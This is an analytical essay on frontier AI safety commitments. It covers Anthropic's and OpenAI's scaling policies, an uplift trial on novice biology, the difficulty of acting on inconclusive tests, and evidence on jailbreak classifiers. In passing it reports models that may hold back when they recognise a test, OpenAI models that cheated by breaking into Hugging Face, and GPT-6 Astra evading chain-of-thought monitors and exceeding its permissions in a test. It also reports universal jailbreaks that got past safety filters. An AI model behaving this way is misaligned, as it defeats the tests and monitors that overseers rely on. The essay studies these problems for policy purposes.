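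In 2025, OpenAI adopted a provision that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close in the case of the weapons adviser. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon, Anthropic will keep its filters at least as strong as its original ones. It expects this to meet its recommendation for the industry but does not guarantee it.

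The gap is wider for a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such a model even against well-funded teams, probably with security at the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. So its promises are firmest where it already has the safeguards. None of the policy's four thresholds is about hacking, so a result like AISI's Zero Energy would not by itself cross any of them.

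Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. Outside review is compulsory if a model can automate AI research on a large scale and the company has removed important details from its public risk report, or if the trust asks for one. In October 2026 Anthropic also agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

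Critics want the policy to bind the company more tightly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic has supplemented the policy with a weaker compliance document, which has no binding rules on models used only inside the company.

### Escape clauses

A company that keeps its promise while its rivals continue may lose influence without making anyone safer. METR's 2023 proposal therefore included an escape clause, which Karnofsky's post reproduces. A developer could continue to build more capable models if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to alert its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

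In 2024, Karnofsky suggested a simpler provision that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if someone who wasn't keeping them was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's 2025 provision depends on what a competitor releases, which is easier to observe than what the competitor is about to build. But if every company had such a provision, one careless release could give all of them grounds to lower their standards.

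Under METR's proposal, a developer without the required safeguards stops unless it can justify going on. Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses this default. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. If it is unsure about its rivals, the policy allows it to continue, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

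Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research on a large scale. Anthropic would not have to delay anything if a model crossed only the weapons threshold.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and using the escape clause when the time came. He rejected this because he expected nobody would be alarmed. A company may be unable to show that the risk is low long before it can persuade others that the risk is high, and a declaration made in that period might only teach other developers that they can drop promises that become inconvenient. Anthropic kept part of METR's idea. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because of what others are doing, it must publish its reasoning, including what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

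### Did the approach work?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged the whole approach in comments on Karnofsky's post in February and March 2026. He argued that no company or country had really signed up to if-then commitments, that the few that tried had regretted it, and that no test was clear enough to act as a trigger. He also thought the approach had used people and money that could have gone into direct regulation, by which he meant measures that slow AI development now, such as making companies liable for harm or stopping the construction of data centres.

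Karnofsky replied that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behave and made later regulation easier. He agreed that there was less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped. But he thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate slowdown, for which he had seen almost no appetite.

The record on triggers mostly supports Habryka. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because the best tests kept changing. Instead, it required itself to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a vague trigger can still lead to action. Anthropic switched on its weapons filters in May 2025 without proof that its model was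 dangerous, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

The filters are also evidence against Habryka's claim that the approach produced no responses, though he is right about the most demanding response, a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the company withdrew the commitment to pause nine months later. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that the text always allowed revisions, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave. He also says the change took about a year of effort. That gives some protection against a hasty decision, but other people can't safely plan around a promise the company can rewrite.

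Karnofsky's claim about company behaviour is well supported for Anthropic, where he saw the work from inside, although he is judging a policy he helps to run. His account is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A change in behaviour also doesn't show how far the risk fell. Habryka guesses that a serious attacker could get past the filters with about ten hours of work. Another participant in the discussion replied that his team's bypass of the biology filters had taken about 40 hours, and that the flaw was fixed after they reported it.

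Lawmakers have adopted part of the if-then approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Habryka counts the EU law as a success for direct regulation, since it places duties on developers without waiting for a model to cross a capability threshold. Karnofsky says lawmakers have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. The laws therefore support his claim that company policies can help lead to regulation, but they don't yet contain the binding responses to dangerous capabilities that he hoped for in 2024.

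The claim about wasted effort is the hardest to check. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved into if-then plans. But he also conceded that he had overstated some of his figures, and estimated that the policy drove 15 to 20% of Anthropic's safety work. A senior member of METR replied that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. Another participant listed more than a dozen staff who had been involved in AI safety for years. Even an accurate count wouldn't show that the same people could have won stricter laws.

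When the two men argued, neither could point to a law that had slowed AI development, so Karnofsky's doubts about an immediate slowdown were fair. The case for those doubts has since weakened. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In November he announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait is voluntary, but it applies whatever the tests find.

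## When tests neither show danger nor rule it out

An if-then commitment depends on someone judging from test results whether the model has met the condition. If the evidence never settles that, the plan can go unused even though the company has agreed to it and has the safeguards ready. Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a test.

METR's 2023 proposal treated danger as a single line that a model would cross at some point. Karnofsky, who had helped to design this kind of policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this was a mistake, because there are two lines and they may be far apart. A developer crosses one when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and the other when it can persuade outsiders that the risk is high. He calls the space between them the grey zone, and he expects companies like Anthropic to be in it for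 a long time.

He also admits that the early proposal "overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world". He thinks it overestimated politicians as well, because few of them wanted to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe.

Inconclusive test results are a bigger obstacle to some responses than to others. A company can add filters to its own product if it convinces itself that they are worthwhile, but a law or a joint slowdown needs support from people who may see no reason to act when the danger is uncertain. Anthropic had hoped that reaching each threshold would help it bring in governments and other companies, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

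Karnofsky's example is biology. When Anthropic switched on its weapons filters in May 2025, it had crossed the first line. Nine months later, after much work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Other companies were in a similar position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 after announcing that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

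### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with practical biology comes from the laboratory trial that CSIS cited. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

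Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

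The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modestly lower chance of success to one more than two and a half times as high. The researchers estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and on average they mastered growing cells about six days sooner.

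These results give a fair amount of support to people who think the danger is exaggerated. Models that beat experts on written biology tests gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing the work. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A very large benefit now looks unlikely for similar beginners using similar models.

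People who are worried can reply that the most likely effect is still positive, and that the participants were not especially good at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. A determined group might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the researchers also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and never asking anyone to combine the steps into a single project.

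Even a numerical threshold wouldn't have settled the argument. Karnofsky's threshold for a weapons adviser was a 10% chance of success for someone with six months to spare. The trial's four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so it could not have shown whether the models were above or below 10%. The trial also lasted two months instead of six and stopped far short of producing a weapon.

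Karnofsky mentions a "well-resourced randomized controlled trial (results forthcoming)" without naming it, but it is almost certainly the trial by Hong and colleagues. On the day his post appeared, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the ambiguity, and linked to their paper. Hong and colleagues also thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study. The only detail that doesn't fit is the word "forthcoming", since the paper is dated six days before Karnofsky's post.

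The trial was slow as well as inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still at work, and the results took another six months to appear. Anthropic complains that by the time anyone finishes such a study, more powerful models are available. A company that waits for a trial like this before acting will usually be deciding about an older model.

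### Why a clear score may not settle the question

Quicker tests have a different problem. They become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. When models failed these tests, the results supported a claim that the risk was low. Now that models pass, Anthropic can no longer make that argument, but passing doesn't give it a good argument that the risk is high either.

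The same thing can happen with a very hard test. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run, so the result doesn't show how much harder a network it could manage. AISI could distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Astra only by the cost of each success. AISI also couldn't conclude that the model would get past a security team, because the simulation had none.

Whether a test result triggers a commitment depends heavily on the commitment's wording. GPT-6 Astra would clearly have triggered a company's promise to act when a model took over Zero Energy, but people would still be arguing about whether it had triggered a promise to act when a model could take over a typical company's network. The narrower promise is easier to apply, but it is useful only to the extent that the test resembles the real danger.

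Models may also recognise that they are in a test, because a simulated company can look too tidy or a task may resemble published test questions. A model that notices might refuse, hold back or behave better than it would with a real customer. This makes a clean result much weaker evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose testers start with a 50% estimate that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test catches nine in ten models that have it and try their best. A clean result lowers the estimate to 9%. If a capable model has an even chance of spotting the test and holding back, a clean result lowers it only to 35%. Nobody knows the right figures for a real model, so two experts can disagree about how reassuring the same clean result is.

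Testers can make the setting more realistic, or train the model on similar tasks so that it has less opportunity to hold back. Success is harder to fake than failure, but a model that knows it is being tested may cheat, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Its score is then poor evidence of the skill the test was designed to measure, even if the cheating reveals another skill that is just as alarming.

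People can agree on a test score and still disagree about the harm. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much help to a beginner counts as meaningful. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses the word "significant". Even if Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 times is right, whether it meets that threshold depends on how many people would try and how likely they already were to succeed. A 1.4-fold increase would leave a danger that was close to zero still close to zero, but it would be serious for something that happens every month.

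Company policies give little guidance on this step. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the frameworks' median score for analysing and evaluating risk is 17%. A framework that combined the best answer from every company would have scored only 39%.

### Pressure on the people who judge

An unclear result has to be interpreted, usually by people who work for the company that stands to lose from a finding of danger. Karnofsky felt pressure over Anthropic's next thresholds because they would have required a slowdown, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company and do the public little visible good. The pressure also affected judgements about safeguards, because deciding that its protections were on track was another way for the company to avoid a pause.

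The response that a finding would trigger can affect the finding even if nobody lies. Suppose a company loses 20 units if it says that a model is below the threshold and the model turns out to be above it. If saying "above" only means adding filters, which loses the company 2 units, it does better by saying "above" whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold is higher than 10%. If saying "above" means a pause that loses it 18 units, the chance has to be higher than 90%. When the testers think the chance is 50%, the company does better by saying "above" in the first case and "below" in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

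Part of that difference is reasonable, since a more burdensome response should need stronger evidence. But if a company publishes only the conclusion "below the threshold", outsiders can't see the evidence or tell whether the testers thought the chance of danger was 5% or 85%.

Escape clauses can distort judgement too. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had retained its promise to pause but used the clause to avoid pausing, the company would have had a reason to claim that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot.

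Anthropic responded in 2026 by making the consequences of an unwelcome conclusion milder. Its new risk reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest when such a conclusion doesn't stop the company's work. He is probably right, but an honest report of high risk may then not lead to any action. GovAI expects a report that finds unacceptable risk and still justifies release to draw a much weaker reaction than a pause would have.

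### Moving the threshold

A company that doesn't want to declare a threshold crossed can also rewrite the threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings of company frameworks. One threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way. No test run before the model goes into use can show that it meets the new condition, so the response can't begin until the speed-up it was meant to prevent is already happening.

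Another edit seems easier to defend. The earlier text ruled out releasing a model whose risk was "high", and the later one allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Safeguards do reduce risk, but it matters who checks whether they have reduced it enough.

GovAI found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to argue at that point that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only a much higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment without a formal threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why it removed cyber operations, and suggests that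 the company may now think hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines provisions like OpenAI's, which can have a similar effect even if no one changes a threshold. A company that measures its risk against what rivals have already released can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger, and so can each company that follows it.

A photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then changed them as competition grew. The caption doesn't name the companies or cite a source. The twelve may be the companies that, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), had published safety policies by December 2025, but that doesn't explain where the figure of nine comes from.

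A similar claim with named companies is much narrower. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, accused four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) of "moving the goalposts". The reviewers' complaint was that these companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause, which changes the response but not necessarily the threshold. The figure of nine shouldn't be relied on until someone produces the list.

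The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the companies have published fuller frameworks, but criticizes these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and not making clear who decides. When a threshold is vague, a company has less need to change it.

Some people propose "retroactive" if-then commitments to prevent thresholds from moving. Developers would act as if they had made promises several years ago and now had to keep them. In 2020, for example, a developer might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Supporters argue that models have since done these things or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and developers have put them in place. Doubt about whether a model quite met the condition would not justify continuing,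 because the commitments are meant to restrict models that look potentially dangerous.

The proposal is a useful check on how far standards have slipped, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But it is a weak rule for making decisions. Nobody made these promises, so whoever writes them today already knows which conditions the models have met. Gekker and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem by having people argue about thresholds before the results are in. People in 2020 could also have been wrong about what would be dangerous. Many might have chosen beating experts on a virology test, which Hong and colleagues have since shown to be a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory. It would be fairer to hold companies to thresholds they published and later dropped, such as Anthropic's threshold about junior researchers.

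### Acting on an unclear result

The simplest remedy is a precautionary trigger, which starts the response when the developer can no longer rule out the danger. Several companies added safeguards on this basis in 2025, and it works well when the response imposes little burden. In the earlier worked example, switching on prepared safeguards is worthwhile for society as a whole once the chance of danger is above 12.5%, but withholding the model is better still only above 75%. Most of the grey zone lies between those two figures. A developer with no safeguards ready should withhold the model at anything above 25%, so good preparation makes acting on an unclear result much less burdensome.

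A precautionary trigger is harder to sustain when the response is a long pause. Almost any advanced model might be dangerous in some way, and a company that had to pause whenever it couldn't rule this out would soon start looking for reasons to conclude that its models were safe.

Regulators could go further and require developers to make a convincing case that a model is safe before releasing it, rather than blocking release only when tests show danger. Karnofsky says he would recommend this regime, modelled on the approval of new medicines, if governments wanted one. When tests are inconclusive, the doubt would count against release. But someone would have to decide how strong the case must be. If the standard is low, companies will always meet it. If it is very high, perhaps nobody could meet it for the most capable models, and the rule would amount to a ban that lawmakers had never openly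 voted for. The regime also depends on a political appetite for regulation that Karnofsky says he overestimated.

Both remedies work better with outside judges, who don't lose money when they find that a model is dangerous. Anthropic has been slow to make outside review compulsory, and Karnofsky gives some practical reasons. A reviewer who had seen the company's secrets could criticise it publicly, and the company would find it hard to answer without revealing them. Government agencies may not want to pass public judgement on particular firms. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the small world of AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviewing. METR, which Anthropic chose in October, first proposed the kind of policy that Anthropic follows, so it isn't a complete outsider either.

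These are reasons to create more reviewers. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could help by committing to work with new ones, to show them there is demand. Access has since improved. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. However, the evaluators' job is to monitor safety practices, and the promise doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

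An outside judge can remove the pressure to find a model safe, but can't supply missing evidence. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI, and the result was still ambiguous. Judges could publish how likely they think it is that a model has crossed the threshold, instead of a yes or no. A response plan could then require filters at a 15% chance and a delay at 75%, and a company that disagreed would have to dispute the estimate in public.

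## Safeguards switched on by a test result

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections because they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Both companies had already published how they would respond to such results, although OpenAI had left out the most important part of its plan for a model like Astra.

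### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time had numbered levels of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models were at ASL-2, which included training them to refuse requests for help with weapons. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the same rule applied if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold, so the policy already covered unclear results.

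The first warning came from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. The company wanted to have the protections ready in time and start finding their faults.

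Three months later, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released it with the ASL-3 protections switched on. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, had improved less, and Anthropic left it at ASL-2.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block anything that could help with a weapon. Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to the danger, and clearly harmless. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones and let the acceptable ones through. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

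Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on question after question, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Its expert advisers thought a beginner would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, Anthropic has several ways to learn about it. Slower and more thorough classifiers check conversations afterwards, contractors watch public forums and black markets, and the bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report. Anthropic can then retrain the classifiers on examples of the new jailbreak. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

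Classifiers cannot stop someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere, so ASL-3 also required better protection of the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software. One unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary.

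### How a published goal coordinated the company

Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak as they are without something very much like its policy. The researchers who developed the classifiers that guard against jailbreaks prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to do so. They also needed help from other departments, where many people were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks a goal like this normally fails because only some people make it a priority, while good protection needs nearly everyone involved to do their part.

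The published requirement gave everyone the same goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work. Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped, because when someone later proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This is weak enforcement, but it affects small decisions that no outside auditor would see.

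Karnofsky is less sure that the company chose the right work. He is "pretty uncertain" whether it should have put so much effort into jailbreak protections. He thinks the security requirement led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which was good. But he thinks it also led the company to concentrate on protecting weights, and perhaps to neglect many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

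### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each kind of danger, one of which is "High". A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must protect the weights of a High model and have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before OpenAI uses it widely internally.

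Under the framework, staff should start building safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. OpenAI followed this rule in biology. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching High and described the safeguards, expert advice and extra testing it was preparing. The next month, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as High without having established that the model met the definition.

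The warning in cybersecurity was clearer. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that success rates on OpenAI's internal hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said that coming models might reach High, and described measures such as tighter access, better monitoring and training models to refuse abusive requests. In February 2026 it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. Both designations therefore came after OpenAI had warned the public and started some of the work on safeguards, as at Anthropic, and neither required it to give up a product.

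### GPT-6 Astra and an unfinished plan

The framework's higher threshold, "Critical", was meant to have much more serious consequences. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

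OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights.

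OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended operating system and used one to gain more control than it was allowed.

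Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used this evidence to justify the less serious label, "High", but it chose Critical, so commercial pressure doesn't always decide how a company reads an ambiguous result. The label delayed the release only briefly, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical.

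The framework had prescribed a different order of events:

| Stage | What OpenAI wrote in April 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any model is Critical | It expected to update the framework first | It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August |
| When a model is Critical | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level | It paused Astra work that missed its new requirements and continued work that met them |
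| Before release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | It judged its safeguards sufficient and restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules was unfinished. OpenAI can still argue that it kept its promise, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed that level it had specified and applied new requirements. But it had never published a standard for Critical safeguards against which anyone could check those requirements. Within four weeks, the company wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it and approved the release. It had agreed on the trigger years earlier but worked out most of the response only after the trigger was met.

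The response was still substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with quick checks of the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting for systems that met the new rules.

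Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at release, Astra would help ordinary users with defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but would not write attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

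### Do the safeguards stop a determined attacker?

Anthropic's best evidence, described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), comes from a public contest to break an earlier version of its classifiers. Contestants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33.

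Averaged over the eight questions, the answers contestants got also contained about 30% fewer of the details graders looked for than answers from a model with no protections. Part of that gap probably arose because contestants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

Anthropic used smaller classifiers in its products than in the contest and set them to give fewer false alarms, and it concedes that they may be easier to beat. They blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for an older system. Anthropic already knew about these attacks, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a new one.

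Karnofsky imagined that someone might spend six months of full-time work on making a weapon. Anthropic's figure of 50 hours to find a jailbreak is about 5% of that, so a person with the skill to find one is unlikely to give up because of the delay. Habryka's guess is that a serious attacker would need only about ten hours. The classifiers do much more to stop people without that skill, who were Anthropic's main worry. A beginner who needs help with biology would now usually need to be good at breaking AI safeguards as well.

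A beginner could also use a jailbreak that someone else had published. Anthropic expected a highly effective one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because the company would notice and fix the flaw. In one experiment, retraining a classifier on known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took less than an hour to make and one or two hours to test, though deploying it could take days. It also gave more false alarms, up from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

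This protection works well if an attacker needs help for weeks, since a jailbreak that stops working after a day leaves most of their questions unanswered. It works less well if the attacker can get a detailed plan in one afternoon and follow it alone. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but says it can't be confident. It also thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy a secret jailbreak and keep using it, because other people would probably discover and report the same flaw.

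The evidence on OpenAI's cyber safeguards is more worrying. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. Expert testers are more skilled than most criminals, but a capable hacking group would also have experts and might need only one successful session to do damage.

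OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for later models. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, attacking models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests specifically to beat earlier models. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar tricks.

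With a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts if each attempt were independent. The classifiers around the model should catch some of those attempts, and OpenAI can make Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone understates the protection. But it is a poor measure of protection against someone who keeps trying with new accounts.

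OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen this evasion mainly in tests that asked for it, and Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. But Astra's ability to evade the monitors weakens the safeguard that is supposed to catch it if its training fails.

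None of these results shows how much the safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a way to estimate this. Testers would measure how long each safeguard delays an attacker, then put those delays into a model of how many people would try to cause harm, how much the AI could help them and how many would give up. A company could then set a limit on the estimated risk and change its safeguards if new jailbreaks pushed the estimate over that limit. Anthropic instead promised "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, because it thought nobody could yet confidently quantify the danger. Anthropic's caution is understandable, but even rough numbers would let outsiders see the assumptions behind a release.

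### Why state-proof security did not follow

Anthropic's ASL-3 security was designed to protect against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state attackers who target the company specifically. When staff began to prepare for the next level, which seemed to require protection against such attackers, Karnofsky found that the earlier urgency had gone. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

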